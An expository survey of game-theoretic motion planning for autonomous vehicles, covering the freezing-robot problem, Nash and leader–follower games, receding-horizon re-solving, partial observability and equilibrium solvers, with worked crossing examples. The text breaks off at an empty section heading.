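# Game-theoretic planning for autonomous vehicles under partial observability: receding-horizon Nash games and contingency plans

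## Why is it hard to plan a path when other road users react to it?

Game-theoretic planning is a family of methods for choosing an autonomous vehicle's path by modeling each surrounding car, cyclist and pedestrian as a decision-maker with its own aims. Because the vehicle and the other road users respond to each other, the planner computes all their paths together, whereas a conventional planner forecasts where the others will be and treats them as moving obstacles. Engineers call the vehicle they are planning for the *ego vehicle*. Its plan is a *trajectory*, a sequence of positions, speeds and control inputs over the next few seconds.

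When the ego vehicle merges from an on-ramp, it must find an acceptable gap in the main road's traffic before its lane runs out. *Analytical Formulation of Autonomous Vehicle Freeway Merging Control with State-Dependent Discharge Rates* (2025) divides this gap into a lead gap, to the car in front, and a lag gap, to the car behind. If neither the present gap nor the next one is acceptable, the vehicle waits. A usable gap soon appears in light traffic, but in dense traffic there may be none until another driver makes one. Whether the driver behind slows down to do so depends partly on what the ego vehicle does. *Driving is a Game* (Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a driver changing lanes may nudge towards the next lane to get the car behind to yield.

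### Predicting first and planning second

Most existing systems still predict first and then plan, according to *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025). A prediction module forecasts the motion of nearby road users, sometimes by simply assuming constant velocity, and a planning module then looks for a trajectory that stays clear of the forecasts. This works well on ordinary roads, where, according to Distelzweig and colleagues, even lightweight rule-based planners perform almost perfectly. These planners struggle with dense lane changes and merges.

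In such a pipeline, the plan does not affect the forecast. *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues, 2018) describes the other cars as "unalterable moving obstacles". On the ramp, the forecast for the driver behind is the same whether the ego vehicle edges over or sits still. If the forecast is that this driver will close the gap, the gap is closed for every trajectory the planner considers, and the best remaining option is to wait. When the planner runs again a second later, it reaches the same result with less ramp left.

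*Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the "freezing robot" problem for robots moving through crowds of pedestrians. Once the surroundings become complex enough, the planner rates every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary detours. Poor forecasting seemed the obvious cause. A simple forecast adds uncertainty at every future time step, so the region each person might occupy grows until together these regions cover the floor. More precise forecasts do help when the crowd is sparse.

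More accurate predictions cannot solve the problem, as Trautman (2013) argues in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*. Suppose the planner knows every pedestrian's future path exactly and must find a route between them. As more people enter a room of fixed size, the free space shrinks and the cost of the best remaining path rises. Uncertainty about their paths can only raise that cost further, because each person then blocks more of the floor. The robot freezes because the planner treats people's paths as fixed, even though people would move to make room. For example, three people walking shoulder to shoulder would part to let the robot through, but a planner that forecasts each of them separately, however accurately, sends it around the whole group.

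Trautman tested robot planners in a Caltech dining hall at lunchtime, over 488 runs. A planner with no model of cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as one that modelled people and robot making room for each other. At densities near one person per square metre, the cooperative planner did about as well as human operators steering the robot remotely. In one run without the cooperative model, the robot swerved so widely around people that it hit a wall. Freezing and its evasive variants therefore affect safety as well as delay.

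The result may not carry over to roads, because pedestrians move at walking pace and can step aside in any direction, while drivers cannot. The closest driving test is in *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2026), which compares planners that use the same learned predictor and search method but combine prediction and planning differently. In a simulated merge into an adjacent lane, predict-then-plan completed the merge in 37.5% of runs, compared with 75% for a planner that made a new forecast for different candidate trajectories of the ego vehicle. On an on-ramp, predict-then-plan was slower, averaging 1.49 metres per second against 2.45, but it collided in 10% of runs while the other planner had no collisions. At an unprotected left turn, predict-then-plan deadlocked in 15% of runs, against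 5% for the other planner.

These are small numbers, since 15% of 20 runs is three runs and 5% is one. The adjacent-lane percentages do not fit the stated 20 runs (37.5% of 20 is 7.5), though all of them fit 16. The surrounding cars followed a driver model with adjustable cooperativeness, so the experiment did not test human reactions. It supports the broader idea of connecting the forecast to the plan, rather than game theory in particular, because the better planner does not solve a game.

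Choosing the ego vehicle's trajectory first and assuming that everyone else will fit in with it does not work either. Fisac and colleagues object that this treats the human as a pure follower, who must observe or exactly predict what the vehicle will do several seconds from now and who never tries to influence it in return. The vehicle then drives aggressively. Mustafa and colleagues found a similar problem on the on-ramp, where three planners whose forecasts depended on the ego vehicle's plan in more limited ways collided in 15% to 25% of runs because the forecasts were too optimistic about other cars giving way.

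### The merge as a game

Game theory can model how road users influence each other. A *player* is any road user modeled as choosing its motion to lower its own cost. A *strategy* is a player's plan of action. A *cost function* is a formula that scores the outcome for one player based on factors such as delay, discomfort and closeness to others, with lower scores being better. The situation is a game because each player's cost depends on the others' strategies as well as its own.

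A simple version of the merge has two players, the ego vehicle and the driver behind, who each choose at the same time whether to go or yield. In each cell below, the first number is the ego vehicle's cost and the second is the other driver's. The numbers are illustrative.

| | Other driver goes | Other driver yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Ego vehicle goes** | 100, 100 | 0, 2 |
| **Ego vehicle yields** | 2, 0 | 4, 4 |

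If both go, they crash, and each receives a penalty of 100. If one goes, the other yields and loses a little time. If both yield, they brake, neither moves into the gap, and they have to start again.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing its own alone. "Ego goes, other yields" is an equilibrium because switching alone would raise the ego vehicle's cost from 0 to 4, or the other driver's from 2 to 100. "Ego yields, other goes" is an equilibrium for the same reasons. Both going is not an equilibrium, since either player could cut its cost from 100 to 2 by yielding. Both yielding is not one either, since either player could cut its cost from 4 to 0 by going.

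In a third equilibrium, both players choose at random. Let *q* be the probability that the other driver goes. The ego vehicle's expected cost is then 100*q* if it goes and 2*q* + 4(1 − *q*) = 4 − 2*q* if it yields. It is indifferent when the two are equal, which gives *q* = 4/102, a little under 4%. The game is symmetric, so the ego vehicle must go with the same probability to make the other driver indifferent. This is a poor way to merge because both cars yield about 92% of the time, they crash about once in 650 attempts, and each has an expected cost of 3.9, almost double the yielding driver's cost in either of the other two equilibria.

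That 4% also explains why the planner on the ramp hesitates. Against a fixed forecast, going is worthwhile only if the other driver's probability of going is below 4/102. Forecasts about a stranger in dense traffic are rarely that certain, so the ego vehicle yields. If the other car runs the same software, it yields too. Apart from the crash, this is the only outcome in which either car could do better by changing its own action.

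A planner that solves the game avoids this inconsistency. *Game-Theoretic Motion Planning for Multi-Agent Interaction* (Peters, 2026), a Delft dissertation, uses the other players' part of an equilibrium as the forecast and the ego vehicle's part as the plan, so each already takes account of the other. But a game can have several equilibria, and solving it does not settle which one the players will follow. If the ego vehicle follows an equilibrium in which it goes first while the other driver follows one in which the other car goes first, they collide, even though each is playing its part in a valid solution. Drivers use right of way, speed, position and habit to settle who goes first, and a planner needs the same information to choose an equilibrium.

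Treating everyone on the road as one team that minimises a single shared cost would be simpler, and it would still capture how the players' decisions depend on each other. Peters objects that this forces the players to share an objective, so nudging, blocking and other competitive moves do not arise naturally. In the table, the two costs add up to 2 in either cell where one car goes first, so a team has no reason to care which car that is. If the ego vehicle's cost of letting the other car past rises from 2 to 3, the team solution is for the other driver to yield, because that total is now lower. But the other driver's cost of going first is still zero, so that driver has no new reason to yield, and "ego yields, other goes" is still an equilibrium of the game. Distelzweig and colleagues say more generally that joint planning of this sort often assumes full compliance and can end up overconfident.

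Another alternative is end-to-end learned driving. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) describes a fully end-to-end system as one that maps raw sensor data directly to control commands. Such a system need not contain a cost function for the driver behind or compute an equilibrium, and it may learn how people react from its training data. However, many systems trained end to end still have a prediction stage that feeds a planning stage. *Fully Unified Motion Planning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) attributes overly conservative driving in these systems to a built-in assumption that the ego vehicle will give way. Peters argues against learning the vehicle's own strategy directly from demonstrations because the vehicle must also behave safely in situations the demonstrations don't cover, but this is a starting premise of the dissertation,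 which does not test it.

### Planning again and again

Drivers in a real merge adjust to each other over several seconds rather than making one simultaneous choice. Planners therefore use a *receding horizon*: they plan a few seconds ahead, carry out only the first step, and then plan again from new observations. A planner that models the merge as a game solves a new game each time, starting from the cars' current positions. Peters gives 20 seconds as an example of the planning period. Fisac and colleagues used two periods, with a coarse game covering five seconds guiding a detailed plan covering half a second. Replanning keeps the computation manageable and lets the vehicle correct its course when the other driver does something unexpected. However, replanning alone doesn't prevent freezing. Trautman's argument still applies if each new plan starts from forecasts that don't respond to what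 the vehicle does.

### What the vehicle does not know

So far we have assumed that the ego vehicle knows the whole table. On the road it lacks some of the facts that matter, which is called *partial observability*. Two different kinds of facts may be missing.

One unknown is what the visible road users want. Sensors can measure the position and speed of the car behind, but not its driver's patience. Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu (2026), in *When to Probe and When to Act*, give aggressiveness and attentiveness as examples of traits that vary between drivers and that no sensor observes directly. A driver looking at a phone will go whatever the ego vehicle does, which makes the 100 in the table a real possibility. So the vehicle keeps a *belief*, which assigns a probability to each of several *intent hypotheses* about what the other driver is trying to do. In *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based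 on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (2025), for example, the hypotheses are that the human is acting as leader or as follower, and the robot updates the probabilities by Bayesian inference as it watches the human.

Suppose, in a made-up example, that the vehicle considers the driver behind equally likely to be "determined to go first" or "willing to yield". A determined driver would hold speed with probability 0.9, and a willing one with probability 0.3. If the driver holds speed, the probability of "determined" rises from 0.5 to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15), which is 0.75. The vehicle is still far from certain, and it has less of the ramp left. Wang and colleagues warn that such doubt can freeze a planner even when its predictions have improved. One response is a contingency plan, which starts the same way under every hypothesis and branches later.

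The vehicle may also not know which road users are present. A van parked near a junction creates an *occlusion*, a region the sensors cannot see because something blocks the view, and there may be a cyclist in it. The vehicle cannot infer the cyclist's intention because it has no motion to observe. The game may have the wrong number of players, and even a perfect solution to it can lead to a collision with the one left out. Waiting helps with an undecided driver but may reveal nothing if the van stays where it is, so the vehicle often has to creep forward to get a better view. The van usually also keeps the cyclist from seeing the ego vehicle and making room for it, so the cooperation that resolves a stalled merge is not available until the two can see each other.

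## How is a traffic scene written down as a game?

The go-or-yield table gives each driver two moves, but real drivers simultaneously choose how hard to brake and how far to turn the wheel, many times a second. Planners therefore use a *trajectory game*, in which each player picks a whole trajectory from infinitely many options.

### State, controls, dynamics and costs

The *state* is a list of numbers describing the scene at one time step. Four numbers are often enough for a car: two coordinates, a heading and a speed. The state of the game, *x*(*t*), puts every car's numbers into one list. The *controls* *u*₁(*t*) and *u*₂(*t*) are what each player sets directly during that step, usually steering and acceleration. The *dynamics* are the rule that turns the present state and everyone's controls into the next state:

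*x*(*t* + 1) = *f*(*x*(*t*), *u*₁(*t*), *u*₂(*t*))

The rule for how cars move can be quite crude. *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (Sadigh, 2017) runs its driving experiments in a simulator where each car is a point. The car's heading turns at a rate equal to its speed times the steering input, and its speed rises with the accelerator and falls with friction. Peters explains the theory with an even simpler model, in which two points accelerate freely in a plane. Its state consists of eight numbers, and each time step is, for example, a tenth of a second.

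Each player has its own cost, which adds up a score for every step until the *horizon*, the last step the plan considers. Engineers write the ego vehicle's cost themselves. Fisac and colleagues suggest that it might include fuel, passenger comfort, travel time and safety, and perhaps a penalty for making other cars manoeuvre abruptly. The planner also needs a cost for every other player, and nobody gives it one. (Some of this literature has players maximising a reward, which is a cost with the sign reversed.)

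The last part of the game is its constraints. Some apply to a single car, such as its maximum braking. Others apply to two cars at once, such as the requirement that they not occupy the same place at the same time. In most traffic games, one car's steering has no physical effect on another car, so the players affect each other only through these shared constraints and their costs.

### A crossing and a two-second gap

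Suppose two cars approach a crossing on different roads. Each is 40 metres away and travelling at 10 metres per second, so they would arrive together in four seconds. Assume that the other car will go first, and that both drivers would like two seconds between them. The ego vehicle can slow down and arrive *d*₁ seconds late, and the other car can speed up and arrive *d*₂ seconds early. The gap is then *d*₁ + *d*₂, which falls short of the target by 2 − *d*₁ − *d*₂. Let the costs be

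*J*₁ = *d*₁² + (2 − *d*₁ − *d*₂)²

*J*₂ = *k* *d*₂² + (2 − *d*₁ − *d*₂)²

Both players dislike a short gap equally. Each also dislikes changing its own arrival time, and *k* measures how much the other driver minds speeding up. The numbers *d*₁ and *d*₂ stand in for whole trajectories, whereas a full planner would choose the acceleration at every step.

At a Nash equilibrium, each driver's choice is the best one given the other's. Setting the derivative of *J*₁ with respect to *d*₁ to zero, with *d*₂ held fixed, gives *d*₁ = (2 − *d*₂)/2. Doing the same for the other driver gives *d*₂ = (2 − *d*₁)/(*k* + 1). With *k* = 1, the solution to both equations is *d*₁ = *d*₂ = 2/3. The ego vehicle slows to an average of about 8.6 metres per second, the other car speeds up to an average of 12, they cross 1.33 seconds apart, and each has a cost of 0.889. The gap falls short of the full two seconds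 because providing the rest would increase either car's penalty for altered driving by more than it reduced that car's penalty for the short gap.

If the other driver is reluctant, with *k* = 3, the equilibrium moves to *d*₁ = 6/7 and *d*₂ = 2/7, so the ego vehicle does three quarters of the adjusting. Its best delay rises from 0.67 to 0.86 seconds, although the positions and speeds on the road are the same. If it wrongly assumes *k* = 1 and delays by only 0.67 seconds while the other driver advances by 2/7 of a second, the gap is 0.95 seconds instead of 1.14. No sensor measures *k*, so the vehicle has to estimate it from how the other car moves.

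### When one player's choices limit another's

The crossing game penalises a short gap but allows it. Planners usually forbid collisions, which changes the kind of equilibrium. The moves open to a player then depend on where the others go, whereas in an ordinary Nash equilibrium they are fixed. *Multi-Hypothesis Interactions in Game-Theoretic Motion Planning* (Laine, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2020) defines a *generalised Nash equilibrium* as a Nash equilibrium in which each player's constraints depend in general on the other players' decisions. In this equilibrium, no player can lower its cost by switching to another allowed trajectory while the others keep theirs.

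In the crossing example, suppose the two-second gap is compulsory, so that *d*₁ + *d*₂ must be at least 2, and each driver cares only about its own change of arrival time. If the other car advances by half a second, the ego vehicle must delay by at least 1.5 seconds, and delaying by exactly 1.5 keeps its own change smallest. The other car can't advance by less, because the gap would then be too small. So (1.5, 0.5) is an equilibrium. By the same reasoning, so is (1, 1), and so is (2, 0), where the ego vehicle makes the whole adjustment. Every way of splitting the two seconds is a generalised Nash equilibrium, whatever the value of *k*, so the equilibrium condition doesn't determine which driver should make room.

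One way to settle this is to decide which players must satisfy the collision-avoidance constraint. Laine and colleagues note that this responsibility can fall on both players or only one. For example, when one car approaches another from behind on a highway, the rear car has to keep clear. If the constraint applies only to the ego vehicle at the crossing, the other driver does nothing and the ego vehicle delays by the full two seconds. If it applies only to the other driver, the result is the reverse. Laine and colleagues consider the first arrangement perhaps the safest, but it can leave the car unable to merge into dense traffic. The second is dangerous if the other driver has not accepted the responsibility.

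### Why planners settle for local equilibria

In the crossing game with the soft gap, each player's cost is bowl-shaped in its own variable, so the point where the slope is zero is the best choice overall. Real trajectory games lack this property. Passing in front of another car and passing behind it may both be reasonable plans, but gradually changing one into the other takes the car through a collision. A planner that starts with a plan to pass behind and makes only small improvements will therefore never find the plan to pass in front. This difficulty does not arise in the crossing game because the game fixes the order in advance.

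A *local* equilibrium only requires that no player can do better by changing its trajectory slightly. Peters looks only for local equilibria because Nash equilibria are very difficult to find in general, and in practice checks first-order conditions, which require the slope of each player's objective to be zero once the dynamics are taken into account. These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, since the slope is also zero at a trajectory that is locally the worst for the player. The "equilibrium" a planner finds is therefore usually a candidate for a local equilibrium, and which candidate it finds can depend on where the search began.

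### Leading instead of matching

In a Nash equilibrium each player takes the other's choice as given. In a *Stackelberg game*, or leader–follower game, the leader commits first, and the follower sees the commitment and chooses its best response. The leader can take this response into account when choosing.

Suppose the ego vehicle leads at the crossing, with *k* = 1. It knows that the other driver will respond with *d*₂ = 1 − *d*₁/2, making up half of any delay the ego vehicle cuts. Substituting this response into *J*₁ gives *d*₁² + (1 − *d*₁/2)², which is lowest at *d*₁ = 0.4. The other driver then advances by 0.8 seconds. The ego vehicle's cost falls from 0.889 to 0.8, the other driver's rises from 0.889 to 1.28, and the gap shrinks from 1.33 seconds to 1.2. Leading helps much less against a reluctant driver. With *k* = 3, it lowers the ego vehicle's cost only from 1.47 to 1.44, because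 that driver makes up little of the delay the ego vehicle cuts.

All of this depends on the other driver acting as the follower. The table compares the leader's delay of 0.4 seconds with the Nash delay of 0.67 seconds for four kinds of driver, all with *k* = 1.

| What the other driver does | Advance | Gap if ego leads | Ego's cost if it leads | Ego's cost with the Nash delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
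| Responds to ego's actual delay | 0.8 or 0.67 | 1.2 s | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Keeps to the Nash plan | 0.67 | 1.07 s | 1.03 | 0.89 |
| Also tries to lead | 0.4 | 0.8 s | 1.60 | 1.32 |
| Does not react at all | 0 | 0.4 s | 2.72 | 2.22 |

The ego vehicle gains 0.09 if it is right about leading and loses between 0.14 and 0.5 if it is wrong. In the last row, the cars cross 0.4 seconds apart.

### Cars that set out to influence drivers

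Leader–follower planning became prominent in driving research with *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016). They wanted to replace cars that predict what other drivers will do and then plan defensively with cars that use their effect on those drivers. Sadigh's thesis gives three reasons for not computing a Nash equilibrium: the full game was too hard to solve, people do not solve games in everyday tasks, and it was unclear which equilibrium to choose. In the simplified version, the human computes a best response to the car's planned trajectory, and the car searches for the trajectory that works out best for it given that response. The car replans at every step. The model assumes that the human knows the car's plan, which Sadigh justified by arguing that people can extrapolate what a car is about to do over a short horizon.

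The search depends on an extra term in the slope. A planner that treats the human's trajectory as fixed computes only the direct effect of its own trajectory on its cost. The leader adds the indirect effect, which is the change in the human's response multiplied by the effect of that response on the car's cost. At the crossing, with *k* = 1, the response changes by −1/2 for each unit of *d*₁. At the Nash point the direct slope is zero but the indirect part is +2/3, so the leader can still lower its cost by delaying less.

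Ten licensed drivers tried the method in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Sadigh had learned the human cost function beforehand from demonstrations in a simulator. In the control condition, the car only tried to avoid collisions and make progress. In the experimental condition, its objective also rewarded a particular effect on the human. The car merged in front of people to slow them down, straddled two lanes to make them move sideways around it, and backed up slightly at an intersection to get them to go first. All three effects were statistically significant, although people who had been cut off followed the planned slowdown less closely than a simulated driver who matched the model perfectly.

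The study shows that a car can plan to influence people and succeed. It is weaker evidence that people respond as the model assumes, because nearly any driver brakes when a car moves in ahead, even without working out a best response to the car's next few seconds of motion. The study also tested only one person at a time in a simple simulator, and Sadigh wrote that the human model "would certainly not work well in adversarial scenarios". Sadigh's later overview, *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, explicitly describes the approach as an approximate solution of a Stackelberg game.

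*Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) warned that game-theoretic cars were "starting to become more aggressive", and proposed adding a courtesy term to the cost. The ego vehicle at the crossing can lead without being selfish. If it gives the other driver's cost the same weight as its own, it delays by 0.86 seconds, longer than in the Nash equilibrium. But this makes the car considerate only towards a driver who follows.

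### Leading for half a second at a time

Fisac and colleagues doubted that a driver could foresee several seconds of another car's plan. Their game still has a leader and a follower, but the leader commits to only one step at a time. The car acts, the human sees that action and responds, and then both choose again based on the new situation.

Solving such a game with realistic car models took too much computing, so the planner splits it into an upper level, which is a coarse five-second game, and a lower level, which is a detailed half-second plan. The coarse game moves in half-second steps and tracks only a few quantities, such as the distance between the cars along the road, their relative speed and the ego vehicle's position across the lanes. The planner divides these into a grid of about 74,000 cells and works backwards from the end of the five seconds, finding the ego vehicle's best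 action at each step given the human's likely response. It assumes that the human is more likely to choose better actions but sometimes makes mistakes. This produces a table of how promising each situation is for the ego vehicle. The lower level uses a realistic model of the vehicle and, when evaluating a plan, adds the table's value for the situation in which the half second ends.

Fisac and colleagues tested this on a simulated two-lane highway with a simulated human driver. When the ego vehicle started behind the human in the next lane and had to get in front, the short-range planner alone overtook but never merged, while the two-level planner did both. When it started behind in the same lane, the short-range planner accelerated, then braked and stayed behind. The two-level planner pulled out, passed and moved back in, though it reached almost 40 metres per second, about 5 above its target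 speed. A version with a larger grid first drove up close behind the human to press them to change lanes, and overtook on the other side only if that failed. This was the best plan under its objective, which included a preference for being ahead of the human.

The researchers tested whether the improvement came simply from looking further ahead. They extended the short-range planner's horizon to two seconds and started its search from several different trajectories, which made it too slow for real-time use. It still failed to overtake a human driving at a steady 24 metres per second. It braked abruptly and stayed behind, predicting at every step that the human was about to accelerate out of its way.

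Fisac and colleagues also put Sadigh's indirect-effect term back into the lower level. In the harder merge, the car then moved across before it had passed the human, and they collided. This is the last row of the crossing table in a more realistic setting. The plan suited a driver who makes room in advance, but this driver did not. The result comes from a handful of simulated scenarios with one human model, so it shows that the failure can occur but not how often. Fisac and colleagues preferred to leave the term out, which also took less computation.

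### Fixed trajectories and rules that react

This disagreement stems from a question about what a strategy is. In an *open-loop* game, each player looks at the starting state and commits to a full sequence of controls. An open-loop Nash equilibrium is a set of these sequences, each of which is the best response to the others. In a *feedback* game (also called closed-loop), a strategy is a rule that gives a control for every possible state. At a feedback equilibrium, each rule is the best response to the other rules from every state and at every step. Laine and colleagues describe this as a series of nested equilibrium problems, one for each time step, which makes it harder to compute than an open-loop equilibrium.

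The two can lead to different driving. Suppose the approach to the crossing has three rounds, and in each round the ego vehicle can add some delay and the other car can gain some time. Each car's penalty is the sum of the squares of its own changes, plus the square of whatever is still missing from the two-second gap at the end. With *k* = 1 the cars behave identically, so one row of numbers describes both.

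| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Final gap | Cost to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-loop equilibrium | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 1.71 s | 0.327 |
| Feedback equilibrium | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 1.63 s | 0.370 |
| Open-loop game re-solved every round, looking two rounds ahead | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 1.76 s | 0.333 |

In the open-loop equilibrium, each player spreads its effort evenly because the other's sequence of actions does not respond to what it does. In the feedback equilibrium, each player knows that if it does less now, the other will see a larger shortfall and do more later. Both therefore hold back at first, have to hurry at the end, and are worse off than in the open-loop equilibrium. This kind of waiting occurs in real traffic, and an open-loop model cannot represent it.

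Most receding-horizon planners solve a new open-loop game at every step, as in the third row. Their behaviour differs from the open-loop equilibrium because each game stops at its horizon. In round 1 the planner acts as if the gap had to be ready after two rounds, so it does too much too early. If each game ran until the crossing and nothing unexpected happened, re-solving would reproduce the first row.

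It is not a feedback equilibrium either, because the car makes each plan on the assumption that nobody will react to anything after that moment, which is wrong every time. The car itself does react, raising its next delay from 0.24 to 0.32 if the other driver does nothing in round 1. Peters defends open-loop games as a description of players who ignore what they will learn later, and notes that these games have captured dynamic interaction when planners re-solve them repeatedly. This practical argument does not establish what kind of equilibrium, if any, the repeated solutions produce.

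### What re-solving can be made to guarantee

Benenati and Grammatico (2025), in *Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games as Receding-Horizon Variational Inequalities*, study games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, in which the players steer a shared system towards a known target and the game has no end. They observe that driving and racing applications generally did not analyse whether the system stays stable when the game is solved repeatedly, and that early non-cooperative schemes of this type could be unstable, driving the system away from its target.

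Their remedy is to add a *terminal cost* to the end of each short game to account for everything that would come after it. This cost has to match the type of equilibrium. In the three-round crossing, a two-round planner could add the cost of the third round, assuming the other car's third move stays as planned. It would then choose 0.29 in the first round, as in the full open-loop equilibrium. If it instead added the third-round cost with the other car free to respond to the remaining shortfall, it would choose 0.24, because it would expect a reaction that open-loop play rules out.

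For the open-loop case, Benenati and Grammatico prove that, with the right terminal cost, the short game's solution is the opening part of an equilibrium of the endless game, even with limits on states and controls. The plan must end in a region from which the players can continue without hitting those limits. The rest of the plan then also solves the next game, and if the players keep to it, the system settles at its target. The proof also assumes, among other conditions, that each player could stabilise the whole system on its own.

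The terminal cost that makes repeated short games agree with one long game takes the predicted end state as given, although the player's own choices help to determine it. Benenati and Grammatico show that, as a result, the problem solved at each step is in general not a Nash equilibrium problem for any set of cost functions, so it is no longer strictly a game.

A similar match holds for feedback equilibria when each player predicts that the others will follow their long-run rules after the first step. This result covers games without constraints. If a game has constraints, the result applies only from starting points where they never come into play. The fully constrained feedback case remains open.

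One simulation applied the open-loop method to a platoon, a line of vehicles that each match the speed of the one ahead and keep their distance from it. The horizon was ten steps of 0.1 seconds. The vehicles reached the desired formation without breaking any limits. However, the platoon did not meet the stabilisation condition, so each vehicle first needed an additional local controller. The guarantee applied only from 11.7 seconds, when the vehicles were close enough to formation.

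A platoon suits the theory well because every vehicle can run the same controller. The proof assumes that all players carry out their part of the computed solution, but an ego vehicle at a crossing controls only its own actions. A turning car's dynamics are also nonlinear, and the costs in driving games are seldom purely quadratic.

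## How does a car solve the game quickly enough to replan while driving?

A plan that takes several seconds to compute is out of date before a car travelling at 10 metres per second can use it. The problem is also large. Zhang and Tsiotras (2026), in *Inertia-Corrected Newton Method For Generalized Nash Equilibria in Dynamic Games*, simulate highway merges in which each car adds 120 unknowns, from four state variables and two controls at each of 20 time steps. Going from four cars to eight doubles the unknowns from 480 to 960, but raises the number of constraints from 800 to 2,880, because every pair of cars has to stay apart at every step.

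Several methods can solve such a game, and the crossing game from the previous section is small enough to try most of them by hand.

### Taking turns

*Iterated best response* finds the best trajectory for one player while holding everyone else's fixed, then does the same for the next player, and repeats until nobody's plan changes. The plans then form a Nash equilibrium. Each step is an ordinary planning problem for a single vehicle, so engineers can reuse existing software.

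In the crossing game with *k* = 1, each driver's best response is *d*ᵢ = (2 − *d*ⱼ)/2. If the ego vehicle starts with no delay, the other driver's best response is to arrive 1 second early. The ego vehicle then delays by 0.5 seconds, and the other driver reduces the advance to 0.75 seconds. In the next round, the ego vehicle delays by 0.625 seconds and the other driver arrives 0.6875 seconds early. Each response halves the distance to the equilibrium value of 2/3, so both drivers are within 1% of it after four rounds.

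Convergence is slower when the players' choices depend more on each other. If both drivers were only a tenth as reluctant to change their arrival times, each would respond almost one for one to the other, and reducing the starting error a hundredfold would take about 24 rounds. If the two-second gap is required, any split of it is an equilibrium, so the method stops immediately at whichever split the starting guess leads to.

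The method can cycle forever. Suppose a racing car wants to block the car behind by being in the same lane, while the car behind wants to be in the other lane. The front car moves left, the rear car moves right, the front car follows, and so on. Zhang, Guan and Tsiotras (2026), in *PDO-Split*, name this cycling as a reason standard optimisation methods slow down or fail in competitive games.

The method can still work well in practice. Zhang and Tsiotras note in a second paper from 2026, *Game-Theoretic Control with Constrained Potential Surgery*, that earlier researchers used an accelerated version of it to drive a full-sized autonomous car against a simulated opponent.

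### Working backwards through a simpler game

A game is *linear-quadratic* if its dynamics are linear and every player's cost is quadratic. These games have an exact solution, which a computer finds by starting at the last time step and working backwards.

In the three-round crossing, for example, each driver's best rule in the last round is to make up a third of whatever is still missing from the gap. Given that rule, the best rule in the second round is to make up 2/13 of the shortfall, and in the first round 22/213. These rules produce the feedback equilibrium in the earlier table.

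Driving games are not linear-quadratic, so iLQGames, which David Fridovich-Keil and colleagues introduced in 2020, solves a series of linear-quadratic approximations. It starts with a guess at everyone's trajectories and approximates the game near that guess. It solves the approximate game backwards in time, simulates the resulting control rules forwards to get new trajectories, and repeats until the trajectories converge.

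The repeated passes become computationally demanding as the number of players grows, according to Zhang and colleagues. The standard version also has no hard constraints, so it penalizes collisions but cannot forbid them. Extensions with hard constraints exist, but Zhang and Tsiotras consider them too slow for real-time control.

### Solving everyone's conditions together

Another approach is to write down the conditions that each player's best plan must satisfy and solve them all at once. The previous section solved the soft-gap crossing this way, by setting both drivers' slopes to zero.

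Constraints make the conditions more complicated. The *Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions* give each constraint a *multiplier*, a number that measures how much the player's cost would fall if the constraint were slightly looser. They require four things:

- The slope of the player's cost balances the slopes of the constraints, each weighted by its multiplier.
- The plan satisfies the dynamics and every other constraint.
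- No multiplier on a limit such as a minimum gap is negative.
- The multiplier is zero wherever the plan has room to spare.

If the two-second gap is required and each driver considers only its own change in arrival time, the first condition gives 2*d*₁ = *μ*₁ for the ego vehicle and 2*kd*₂ = *μ*₂ for the other driver. With separate multipliers, every split of the two seconds still satisfies the conditions. Many solvers therefore require both players to use the same multiplier for a shared constraint. This gives *d*₁ = *kd*₂, so each driver contributes one second when *k* = 1, and the ego vehicle contributes 1.5 seconds when *k* = 3. Zhang and Tsiotras adopt this convention because it picks out one set of multipliers and keeps the computation manageable, but a real driver may expect a different split.

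The last KKT condition requires that, for each limit, either the multiplier is zero or the limit is exactly met. Conditions of this kind can be written as a *mixed complementarity problem*, which pairs each bounded unknown with an expression. Either the expression must equal zero, or the unknown must sit at its bound and the expression's sign must show that the bound is holding it there. An unknown without a bound has an equation to satisfy. The standard solver for these problems is PATH, which *Context-Triggered Contingency Games for Strategic Multi-Agent Interaction* (2025) describes as effective but not designed for real-time use.

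ALGAMES, which Simon Le Cleac'h, Mac Schwager and Zachary Manchester published in 2020, handles the limits with an *augmented Lagrangian*. This method penalises violations of a constraint, solves the resulting game, raises the constraint's multiplier in proportion to the remaining violation, and solves again. For the compulsory gap with *k* = 1, a penalty equal to the squared shortfall makes the first pass identical to the soft-gap game, so the gap is 1.33 seconds. The second pass gives 1.78 seconds and the third 1.93. The gap gets closer to the required value with each pass, without needing a very large penalty.

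Within each pass, ALGAMES uses a Newton-type method. A *Newton step* approximates the equations with linear ones at the current guess and takes their solution as the next guess. The equations for the soft-gap crossing are already linear, so one step solves them. In a driving game, the solver must repeat the step, each time solving a large linear system that includes every player.

Newer solvers are faster than both iLQGames and ALGAMES. Zhang and Tsiotras ran 100 random highway merges and 100 random intersections for each number of cars from two to eight, on a single thread of an older desktop processor, an Intel i7-7700K. Their Newton solver was substantially faster than both for every number of cars. It treats constraints that are exactly met as equations and uses a mild penalty to keep the search away from the other constraints. Their other solver can start from trajectories that collide,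 and it tightens the constraints as it proceeds. It was more than four times as fast as RD3G, a 2025 solver that had already replanned 29 times a second for two miniature race cars. All these comparisons come from one group at Georgia Tech testing its own software.

### Solutions that are not equilibria

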